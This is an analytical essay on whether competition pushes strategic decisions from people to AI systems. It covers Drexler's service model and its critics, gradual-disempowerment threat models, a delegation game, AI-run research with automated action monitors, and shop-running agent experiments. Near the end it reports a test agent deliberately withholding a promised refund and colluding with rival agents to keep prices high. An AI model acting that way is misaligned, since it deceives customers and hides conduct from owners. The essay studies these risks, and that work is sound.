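Forecasts are closer to strategic advice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. He concludes that the three models amount to a single oracle with some noise. If n advisers have equally large errors σ and every pair has correlation ρ, the error in their average is

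σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging four advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 would reduce the director's error by only 9 per cent, whereas averaging four with independent errors would halve it.

Spiro's figure may overstate how many mistaken beliefs the models share. He defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who said about 50 per cent to every question would have almost perfectly correlated errors because they faced the same outcomes. His comparison with people is therefore fair only if the figure for people was calculated the same way.

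*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that when models share errors, a client who follows their majority vote can do worse than one who relies on the best single model. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time.

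These results count against polling several advisers, but less against Drexler's design, in which a single critic can challenge the rest. Someone must still recognise when that critic is right. An AI judge may not help, because Kim and colleagues found that models mark wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. Since the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, the director might learn more by replacing one of her five best advisers with a less accurate one that makes different mistakes.

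## Whether competition pushes delegation upward

The water company's director has no competitors, so she can take a month to choose between a reservoir and leak repairs without losing customers. But a rival bank that lets an AI system set its lending policy might find good borrowers sooner, and the bank's directors could lose those borrowers if they insist on thinking for themselves. Drexler accepts that this kind of pressure moves tactical decisions to machines, but his critics think it will move strategic decisions too.

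### The redundant chief executive

Richard Ngo, who discussed the comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model with Drexler several times, summarises the objection in *Comments on CAIS*. Ngo sees no reason for a company to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on the way another system carries it out. He expects companies to take people out of the process for efficiency, and then to merge their narrow AI systems into one that both decides and acts. They may well give it an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers this scenario more relevant than other accounts of how AI could go wrong.

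Ngo also doubts that bounded services can keep up with a single agent, because many tasks don't divide neatly into parts. To write his essay, for example, he had to keep a general impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while constantly revising it, and he can't see how several services would share that work. He expects developers who have to specify what each part does and how the parts connect to lose to those who leave this to training. Drexler's later version of the model partly avoids this disadvantage, since one large model can fill every role. But it still keeps planning, criticism and execution apart, and a company that merged them might work faster.

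A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice harms the company only when she overrules the advice or delays acting on it. If she signs every proposal within a minute, she costs the owners little more than her salary, and they may want somebody to hold responsible when things go wrong. Competition could therefore take away her real authority while leaving her in office.

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise, partly because they are faster. If human review takes up half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the rate of decisions. As the program gets faster, review accounts for more of the delay, so a firm may eventually prefer a system that is worse in other respects but needs no review. A shortage of reviewers can have the same effect. Gwern writes that the US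 Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its drones, and he sees signs that the workload was leading overseers to approve decisions without properly checking them.

Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think will often reach better answers than one that processes whatever people give it. He offers a simple proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool that only answers questions. The agent can always decline to act and just answer questions too, so with enough experience it should match the tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps.

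The proof measures only how well the system performs its task and leaves out divergence loss. Drexler could also accept most of the point about learning, because a system that picks its own chemistry experiments acts within a bounded task, and a government can benefit from this without letting the system choose a defence policy. Gwern thinks the pressure will persist, but he lists several things that may slow the adoption of agents, including regulation, fear of rare disasters and fear that many systems will fail at once. All three probably slow the delegation of nuclear policy more than the delegation of share trades.

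### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from single companies to whole societies. They argue that people could lose control slowly, without any system suddenly seizing power, as AI takes over work that economies, cultures and states now need people to do. Most earlier writers on AI risk had worried about a sudden seizure.

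"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two ways people influence institutions. People have explicit control through voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also tend to serve human interests because they can't function without human participation. For example, a government that needs soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even if it holds no elections. If machines fight the wars and produce the revenue, that reason weakens, even if no law changes.

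Suppose a clerk costs a business £5,000 a month and an AI system does the same work for £1,000. With £10,000, one firm employs a clerk and five systems and gets the work of six clerks, while its rival buys ten systems and gets the work of ten. Investors will prefer the rival, however good the first firm's clerk is. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to affect decisions in the same way, so that companies and states that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. A country's citizens might then remain sovereign in name only. Losing power in one area also makes losses in others worse, since people with less economic power have less influence over politics, and AI-generated culture may change what they ask of their governments.

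Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in Kulveit and colleagues' account put up no meaningful opposition. He says the many feedback loops in that account always make the problem worse. He expects other loops to work against it, as people who see what is happening organise, protest and change the rules. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption might come from social conflict over AI before the most advanced systems exist.

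This is a good objection to treating the decline as inevitable, but it is weaker when people have trouble seeing the decline. The 500 self-employed applicants whom the bank's system refused didn't know that the bank had in effect adopted a policy, so they had nothing to protest against. Opposition in one country also leaves other countries free to continue, and Jedlička himself expects AI to spread at different speeds under different regimes. Whether a country can resist then depends on how much it loses to those that don't.

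### A game with two rivals

A simple game with invented numbers can illustrate what that depends on. Two rivals, such as banks or governments, each start with 3, have equally good AI advisers, and must decide whether to delegate strategy to them. A delegator takes g from a rival that does not delegate, perhaps by moving sooner or choosing better. Any delegator also loses L, the amount by which its divergence loss exceeds whatever it would gain from delegating if it had no rival. If both delegate, neither takes g from the other, but both still lose L.

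| First rival | Second rival | First rival's payoff | g = 2, L = 1 | g = 0.2, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps strategy | Keeps strategy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Delegates | Keeps strategy | 3 + g − L | 4 | 2.2 |
| Keeps strategy | Delegates | 3 − g | 1 | 2.8 |
| Delegates | Delegates | 3 − L | 2 | 2 |

When g is 2, the first rival does better by delegating, whatever the second does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the second keeps its strategy, and 2 instead of 1 if the second delegates. The same is true for the second rival, so both delegate and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if neither had delegated. When g is 0.2, delegating leaves either rival 0.8 worse off whatever the other does, so neither delegates.

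A rival that delegates always changes its own payoff by g − L, so Drexler and his critics disagree about whether g exceeds L. The water company's director put the divergence loss for the reservoir at £20 million and the gains from delegating at £1.3 million, so L is £18.7 million. If she had a competitor, she would have reason to delegate the choice only if keeping it cost her more than £18.7 million in lost business. L is negative for her pump settings, so she would delegate them even without a competitor.

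The game also shows why Drexler's argument depends on both his third and fifth premises. A good option menu keeps g low because the person choosing from it misses little, while the risk of ceding high-level decisions keeps L high. If AI systems became reliably aligned with the people they serve, L could fall below even a very small g, and competition would then push rivals to delegate strategy to machines. That might do little harm, since with g at 0.2 and L at 0.1, both rivals delegate and each gets 2.9.

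### Fear, and losses that fall on other people

Rivals act on their estimates of g, which may be wrong. Suppose g is 0.2, but two governments each fear that it is 2. Both delegate, and each loses 1 to protect itself from a danger that hardly existed. Neither discovers the mistake, because no government has kept its strategic decisions and shown how little it would lose by doing so. Jedlička gives an older example of a belief that produces its own consequences. If enough customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails.

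A government could decide to delegate even if it thought g was probably small. If it assigns a probability p to g being 2 and otherwise expects 0.2, the average is 0.2 + 1.8p, which exceeds an L of 1 once p is above about 0.44.

A government that fears a decisive weapon should also raise its estimate of L, because a system that could defeat a great power's army could do enormous damage to the country that built it if its builders lost control. If the government raises g from 0.2 to 2 because it expects AI to decide wars, it might reasonably raise L from 1 to 3, and then it should still make strategic decisions itself. Governments may raise g without raising L, however, since an enemy's victory is easier to imagine than a failure of one's own machine.

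The person who delegates may also escape much of the loss. A chief executive who plans to retire in three years benefits from profits before then, but the harm from a badly chosen strategy may not come for ten years. If she bears a share s of the loss, she delegates when g is greater than sL. With g at 0.2 and L at 1, she should keep the decision if she bears the whole loss, but will delegate if she bears less than a fifth of it. The rest falls on shareholders, customers or people living near the factory. Upward delegation is therefore possible even when the critics are wrong about the benefits, because she may accept a larger loss to everyone else for a small gain of her own.

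Liability rules can partly correct this. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, and a court could likewise make a company pay for its AI system's strategic mistakes. But courts can't collect from a bankrupt company or compensate people for a nuclear war.

### Whether good menus protect people who use them

Drexler's best reply is that g is small. A government with an excellent menu knows roughly the same strategies as a rival that has delegated. It loses only the time its ministers spend choosing and any value they give up by choosing badly. In the earlier example of two plans worth 10 and 8, even a director who tossed a coin lost only 1 on average. Barak and Edelman doubt that a machine can be much better at long-term strategy, which also suggests that g is small.

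Small losses can add up, though. Suppose a company that lets people choose falls 2 per cent further behind its rival with each major decision. After 40 decisions, it is about 45 per cent (0.98⁴⁰) of the size it would have been. If it loses 0.2 per cent each time, it is still about 92 per cent of that size. The dispute is therefore about fairly small differences that nobody has measured for strategic decisions.

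A good menu of options also doesn't reduce the time people need to decide. If AI systems can simulate a week of board meetings in a few seconds, a company that holds the real meetings may lose an acquisition to one that doesn't. Lohn found that consultation slows cyber strategy. A rival government can skip that consultation. Menus therefore protect people best where circumstances change slowly. For example, a month's discussion does little harm to a thirty-year reservoir plan, whoever the competitors are.

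### Whether owners and voters would notice

Another reply is that powerful people will not knowingly give their power away. Before shareholders approve a plan to put an AI system in charge of their company, they can ask another system whether they would keep control. If it honestly tells them they would not, they can refuse. Voters could do the same with a proposal to automate a ministry. This reply doesn't assume that rivals will cooperate, because self-interest gives each group of owners enough reason to ask.

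It does require honest advisers that work for the owners, and owners who act on what they hear. A shareholder with a cheap adviser may face a company running thousands of more capable systems, which could persuade both the shareholder and the adviser. Even an honest warning may achieve little. Governments have had detailed scientific reports on climate change for decades, yet their joint response has been weaker than the reports call for. A shareholder might also learn that delegation would raise the share price but weaken shareholders' control, and prefer the money.

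A deeper disagreement concerns how much control leaders have now. If a prime minister already does mostly what her party, the civil service and bond investors require, she may not resist a change that suits all three. She could approve each step and feel more powerful, because the AI carries out her instructions on small matters so well that she doesn't notice she is losing control over large ones.

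Competition can reward caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his company's strategy a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and gives rivals a reason to copy them. The blogger thezvi quotes one of his examples in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

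In the game, this would add a reward r to the payoff of a company that keeps strategy in human hands. With g at 2 and L at 1, r would have to be greater than 1 to change the result. Good recruits are very valuable to an AI company, so r might be that large for some practices. But recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, and a company can easily advertise that people make its strategic decisions when they only sign decisions made by AI. Thezvi also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence to lead the race to the top, which encourages others to join both races.

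### Letting AI systems compete while people deliberate

Paul Christiano has suggested a more radical answer, separating deliberation from competition. By competition he means things like making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Deliberation is how people learn about the world, settle their disagreements and work out what they want. He worries that competition pushes people to delegate to whichever AI is available first and to adopt whatever beliefs help them win. When people deliberate, they can wait to delegate until they trust a system's judgement more than their own.

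One way to separate competition from deliberation would be to stop competing until everyone has finished thinking. Christiano considers this very difficult, because rivals would have to halt any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. He prefers to let the competition continue through AI systems. For example, two rivals, Alice and Bob, might each have a system that earns money, provides defence and keeps its owner safe. Alice and Bob could then take as long as they like to decide what they value before telling their systems how to use the influence the systems have gained.

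This would make the size of g unimportant. Alice can delegate the whole contest to a system as fast and ruthless as Bob's, and L stays low because money and security are useful for almost any purpose she might later choose. But she gives up much more than Drexler wants people to, because she hands over the long-term plan and keeps only the choice of aims.

She may also lose some of the choices she meant to think about. If her system floods a valley to produce cheap electricity, she can't restore the villages by deciding ten years later that they mattered more. To prevent this, she would have to forbid some moves in advance, and each prohibition could give Bob an advantage. Supporters and opponents of this approach disagree mainly about how much of a disadvantage it is to keep people in charge. Suppose two teams compete for a week. One tells its AI system to make the team as powerful as possible,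 and the other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must remain in charge. Pessimists expect the first team to win and its people to lose control.

Optimists reply that the extra condition is barely a handicap if people know how to build systems that reliably defer to them. Such a system can gather power by the same means as its rival and still let people decide how to use that power. If people don't yet know how to build one, the condition may be a serious handicap. Suppose a careful company needs an extra month for safety work, which succeeds half the time. The company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind a careless rival to three months ahead. It would finish first half the time if it skipped the safety work. If it does the work, it must start more than a month ahead to finish first, which has a 1 in 3 chance. The safety work must also succeed, so the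 chance that the company finishes first with a system it controls is 1 in 6.

Christiano has other doubts about his proposal. People need to talk to one another to deliberate well, but Bob can use the same conversation to manipulate Alice. This gives each of them a reason to quickly become cleverer than the other, perhaps by relying on an AI system they don't trust. They could deliberate separately, but then they wouldn't learn from each other. If Alice's system pulls far ahead while they are still talking, she also has less reason to compromise with Bob. Both might have preferred to promise each other fair treatment at the start, when neither knew who would win.

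Christiano also admits that competition does some good, because communities that reason badly normally lose influence to those that reason better. If AI systems protected every community's share of the world's resources, a community with terrible habits of thought could spend an enormous fortune on projects that nobody really likes. He still favours separation on balance, though he says he has no settled view on these questions.

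### Agreements and pledges under rivalry

Rivals can also try to limit delegation by agreement. When g is 2 and L is 1, a promise alone doesn't help, since a government that believes its rival's promise can get 4 instead of 3 by breaking its own. A penalty has to cancel that gain of 1, so if inspectors catch only one violation in four, it must be greater than 4. Rivals that meet every year can also punish a violation by delegating in later years. A government that delegates secretly then gains 1 this year but loses 1 in every later year, once its rival delegates too. It has reason to keep its promise if it values each year at least half as much as the one before.

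Either method works only if rivals can detect delegation. Inspectors can count missiles and check that a minister signed a plan, but they can't easily find out whether the minister or an AI adviser chose it. Agreements about formal authority are therefore much easier to enforce than agreements about real authority. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on rivalry between the United States and China, concludes that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AI with general human-level abilities. It proposes new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses.

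The United States and China have made one promise about strategic decisions. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty and provided for no inspections, and Biden left office two months later, so it now depends on whether his successors honour it. Jensen and colleagues' count of similar promises suggests such declarations are popular.

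The game helps explain why. A country with missile submarines can wait before it retaliates, so it gains little by letting a machine give the order, while a mistaken launch would be catastrophic. With g far below L, each side would want to keep a person in control even if the other did not. The statement is therefore weak evidence that rivals can restrain themselves when restraint puts them at a disadvantage. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either country could still let AI systems judge whether an attack is real and draw up the president's options.

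Anthropic's safety policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for its models. In February 2026 the company removed that pledge, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is close to what the critics predict, since the company kept the idea of pausing only for situations in which it would lose little by doing so. The pledge concerned how fast to develop AI rather than who should make strategic decisions, but its removal shows how a company can drop a voluntary limit that its competitors haven't accepted.

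Some people in the industry then asked for limits that would bind everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic called on the leading AI companies to slow or temporarily pause their most advanced work. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier. A rival that suspects a commercial motive is less likely to slow down in response. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing development if that became necessary. They did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated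 research*, they reasoned that no company or country can slow development alone.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He proposed three steps, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*:

1. Companies give independent evaluators continuing access to their offices and systems, much like that of employees.
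2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked growth in capability, with exemptions from competition law where necessary.
3. Governments seek a worldwide agreement, especially with China, and guard against secret violations.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take without slowing down. The other two need rivals to act together, and the proposed exemptions address the risk that competition law, which normally protects customers, could stop companies from agreeing to be careful. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed that development needed to slow down, but ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that putting this into practice was harder. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that other forces were still pushing for faster development.

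A bigger sacrifice followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted to strengthen the model's safeguards and said no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

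The delay shows that a leading company can give up some speed without waiting for an agreement. Anthropic was in an unusually good position to do so, since it had raised $81.3 billion in a record stock market listing less than two weeks before. Six weeks is also short compared with the thirty years a strategy might run. Amodei did not think such measures were enough, and argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. He wanted companies to assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator to be able to ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

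A law like this could change the game's payoffs within one country by imposing a penalty greater than g − L on any company that broke the rules. But Kulveit and colleagues expect people to look for ways around limits on AI, because those who observe the limits fall behind those who don't. A bank required to keep people in charge of lending policy could formally comply by hiring directors who sign proposals quickly, and foreign banks might not have to comply. Regulators would have to examine how often directors understand and change the proposals they receive, and governments would have to persuade other countries to do the same.

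## How the division has moved in chess, AI research and business

For almost thirty years, chess players have worked with machines that calculate better than people do. Their experience is the longest test of whether people keep strategy once machines take over tactics. AI companies have only recently begun to hand over much of their own research to AI, and agents that run whole businesses are still mostly experiments.

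### Engines that learned to plan

In chess, a tactic is a short sequence of forcing moves, such as a double threat that wins a piece however the opponent replies. A strategy is a longer plan, such as weakening the pawns that protect the enemy king. After Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, he proposed that people and computers play as partners. He called this "advanced chess" and tried it in June 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player could consult a chess engine, a program that analyses positions. The engines worked out the consequences of the moves the players were considering, and Kasparov later wrote that this left the players free to concentrate on planning.

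A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers. The advanced chess match ended 3–3, and Kasparov concluded that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. If that left only planning to the players, they seem to have been about equally good at it, though six games are too few to be sure.

Between 2005 and 2008, the website Playchess held a series of "freestyle" tournaments, which any combination of people and computers could enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first one with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The stronger of the two had a rating of about 1,700. Under the Elo system that chess players use, someone rated A can expect to score

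1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

points per game against someone rated B. Without a computer, he could have expected about one point in 180 games against a grandmaster rated 2,600.

The amateurs' skill was in managing the machines. They knew which engine to trust in which kind of position and where to make it search more deeply. They probably didn't plan better than the grandmasters. Kasparov's arrangement, in which the engine calculated and the player planned, was already breaking down after seven years.

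Engines then became better planners as well. In 2017, the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess only by playing against itself. In 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines of the time, it won 28 and drew the other 72. Grandmasters admired how it gave up pieces for advantages that appeared many moves later. Kasparov had expected people to supply that kind of judgement.

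A person can still help such an engine by correcting its rare mistakes, but only if she can recognise them. Suppose she and the engine disagree about 20 moves and she is right about one. Always insisting on her own move would correct one mistake and introduce 19, while always deferring to the engine would leave its one mistake in place.

Correspondence chess gives people the best chance of finding those exceptions. Players have days for each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines. But nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been draws. This may mean people no longer add anything, or that their opponents' engines defend too well for a small contribution to change the result. Either way, a player who just copied a good engine's moves would probably do almost as well.

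Researchers have recently studied how a chess engine should play when a weaker partner makes some of the moves. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested teams in which a coin toss before each move decided which partner would choose it. Engines trained to work with a weaker partner did better in these teams than a conventional engine that was stronger on its own. The weaker partners were programs that imitate human players, so the result may not hold for people. Still, it suggests that an organisation determined to keep people in charge shouldn't automatically choose the adviser that performs best alone.

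Top players still make one strategic decision themselves, which is how to prepare for games they must play without an engine. An engine shows a grandmaster several opening moves of nearly equal strength. She may choose the second or third best because she can remember the variations that follow, or because her next opponent dislikes that kind of position. This resembles Drexler's option menu, and it works because she knows things about herself and her opponent that the engine's score doesn't reflect.

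Wherever the rules allow engines during play, players who wanted to win have handed them the choice of plan, because the engines chose better. Time pressure doesn't explain the change, since it happened even in correspondence chess, where players have plenty of time. Chess therefore supports Drexler's critics on one important point, that machines can overtake people at long-term planning as well as at calculation.

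But every chess player has the same fixed goal, and the engine's programmers share it. The divergence loss is therefore close to zero, which removes Drexler's main reason for people to keep strategic decisions. A game also ends within hours, or months by correspondence, with an undisputed result, and an engine can play millions of practice games at almost no cost. The water company's director has none of these advantages when she chooses a reservoir.

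### Who directs AI research

AI companies choose their own goals, and the results of their research take longer to judge than the result of a chess game. The companies also compete intensely, so if Drexler's critics are right, strategic decisions there should move to machines early.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's employees get broader tasks as they gain experience. A new engineer might repair a faulty export button. A more experienced one might design and run her own investigation into why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what a team should build in the next quarter. These tasks range from tactical to strategic, with the network problem somewhere in between.

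In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude carries out at each level of autonomy. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes four of the levels:

| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | All the work |
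| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task, starting from a high-level prompt | Write the prompt and supervise |
| AL5 | Identifies a problem, decides what work it needs, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

In August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work that Anthropic measured, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent, and none of the work had reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a figure of 1 per cent for March, so almost all of the increase came within five months.

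The 26 per cent is a share of the work and doesn't show how many strategic decisions Claude made. A task at AL4 starts with a prompt, and somebody has to decide that the task is worth doing. People could have decided this themselves every time, or they could have asked Claude what to do next and pasted its answer into the prompt. The index would give the same figure in both cases, although Claude would have real authority over the research in the second.

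The method also leaves room for error, because Anthropic based the index on internal records, such as Slack chat messages, and used its own models to rate the work. A researcher who drops a project after a conversation at lunch may leave no record of the decision, so the index could understate what people contribute. Claude models might also overrate work by other Claude models, and outsiders can't easily check because the records are confidential.

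People no longer approve individual actions. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and an automated monitor screened each action before it took place. According to Mint, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system reviewed what the agents had done and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Staff now control these tactical decisions mainly through the rules they set for the monitors.

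OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar division. In September, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for each day of human work. People still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

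OpenAI classified the text that agents produced, measured in tokens, by type of research work. Coding was the largest category at the start of the year, and other kinds of work then grew, especially technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a very small share. Token counts can understate agents' role in strategy, because a strategic decision can take very few words. An agent might write 10,000 lines of code to carry out a project but only one sentence recommending that project over another.

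How often people intervened is better evidence than success rates of how far the agents could be left alone. Success rates were generally rising, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would have taken a person 4 to 8 hours. OpenAI doesn't separate interventions that corrected a small error from those that changed the direction of the work, and only the second kind would show that people were still supplying strategy.

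In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) examined research judgement more directly by giving agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. In both case studies the agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question. But these authors were unusually well placed to judge because they had already worked on the same questions. A company that used agents to explore entirely new questions would have nobody with that experience to judge the results.

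### Human attention as the bottleneck

The people who direct the agents increasingly limit how fast the work gets done. An internal Anthropic study published in October 2026 found that agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The share of sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring.

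The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could have taken more than half the working week. The share of junior people among Anthropic's technical recruits fell from 27% to 9% between January 2025 and June 2026, and the company now gives more weight to independence and decision-making ability when hiring. This would fit a move from tactical to strategic work, but Anthropic was also growing quickly and reorganising, so the study can't establish that AI caused the change.

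METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since examined how much the agents speed up Anthropic as a whole. It had access to the company's internal data and staff from August to October, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so the scores may exaggerate the real improvement.

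Staff who used the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had raised similar objections to an earlier Anthropic staff survey, citing its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Even if the figure of 12 were correct, the company as a whole could be moving only twice as fast. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the total time would fall from 1 to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half.

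The slow 45 per cent in this example might include waiting for experiments to run, which no decision-maker can avoid. It might also include people choosing projects and checking results, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to delegate those tasks to AI next. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate.

METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant, but it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Outsiders can't properly check this conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most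 informative. McCandlish argued that publishing it would have shown other developers how to go faster.

People have also used their strategic authority to resist pressure for speed. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers ran other experiments on the idle machines, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall, so the managers' decision hardly reduced the total amount of experimentation.

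At both companies, agents now do most of the coding and a growing share of designing and running experiments, while people choose the direction. Speed and a shortage of skilled labour drove the change, and so far the division is the one Drexler predicted. But the agents still need help with many longer tasks, so neither company has reached the point in Ngo's example where a chief executive can't improve on the machine's advice. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months suggests that researchers hand over broader tasks quickly once the agents can do them, as the critics expect.

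### Agents that run a shop

Running a small business involves both tactical decisions, such as the price of a drink, and strategic ones, such as what kind of shop to be. In early 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, ordered from suppliers and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

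Some of the agent's mistakes were simple pricing errors. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, it didn't take the opportunity. Others amounted to a bad policy. Staff talked it into so many discounts that it sold goods at a loss, including metal cubes an employee had requested as a joke. It agreed to stop giving discounts when someone pointed out that nearly all its customers worked for Anthropic, but it started again within days. Like the bank that refused loans to the self-employed, the shop ended up with a strategy through small decisions, and its customers did much to shape it.

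In a second phase later that year, newer models ran the business with better tools and mostly made a profit. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive to set targets and control spending, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment, such as discounts, about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic found it more useful to make the shop's agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. At one point the agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures trading.

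These results support giving AI agents bounded tasks, with rules that people set in advance. Adding a second AI system to supervise the first helped little, perhaps because the same customers can persuade similar models. But Anthropic designed the experiment to find such failures, and competition played no part in its decision to put an agent in charge.

Simulations can test more models over longer periods. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in money and stock. The one person who tried the task finished with $844, but a single attempt is a poor measure of what people can do. The model's results also varied widely, and in its worst run it ended with less than it started with. In another run, it wrongly believed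 it had closed the business, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI.

Later models ran the simulated business much better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year in a revised version of the test. Andon Labs reported that the model had promised a customer a refund and deliberately withheld it, and had arranged with competing agents to keep prices high. Its instructions were to do whatever was necessary to maximise its bank balance. An owner who wanted an honest shop would count that behaviour as divergence loss, but would not discover it from the balance alone. Owners therefore have good reason to keep control of a firm's aims and limits even when an agent earns more than a person would. They may not do so, because they can see a rival's higher profits more easily than its broken promises.

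### What firms say they delegate

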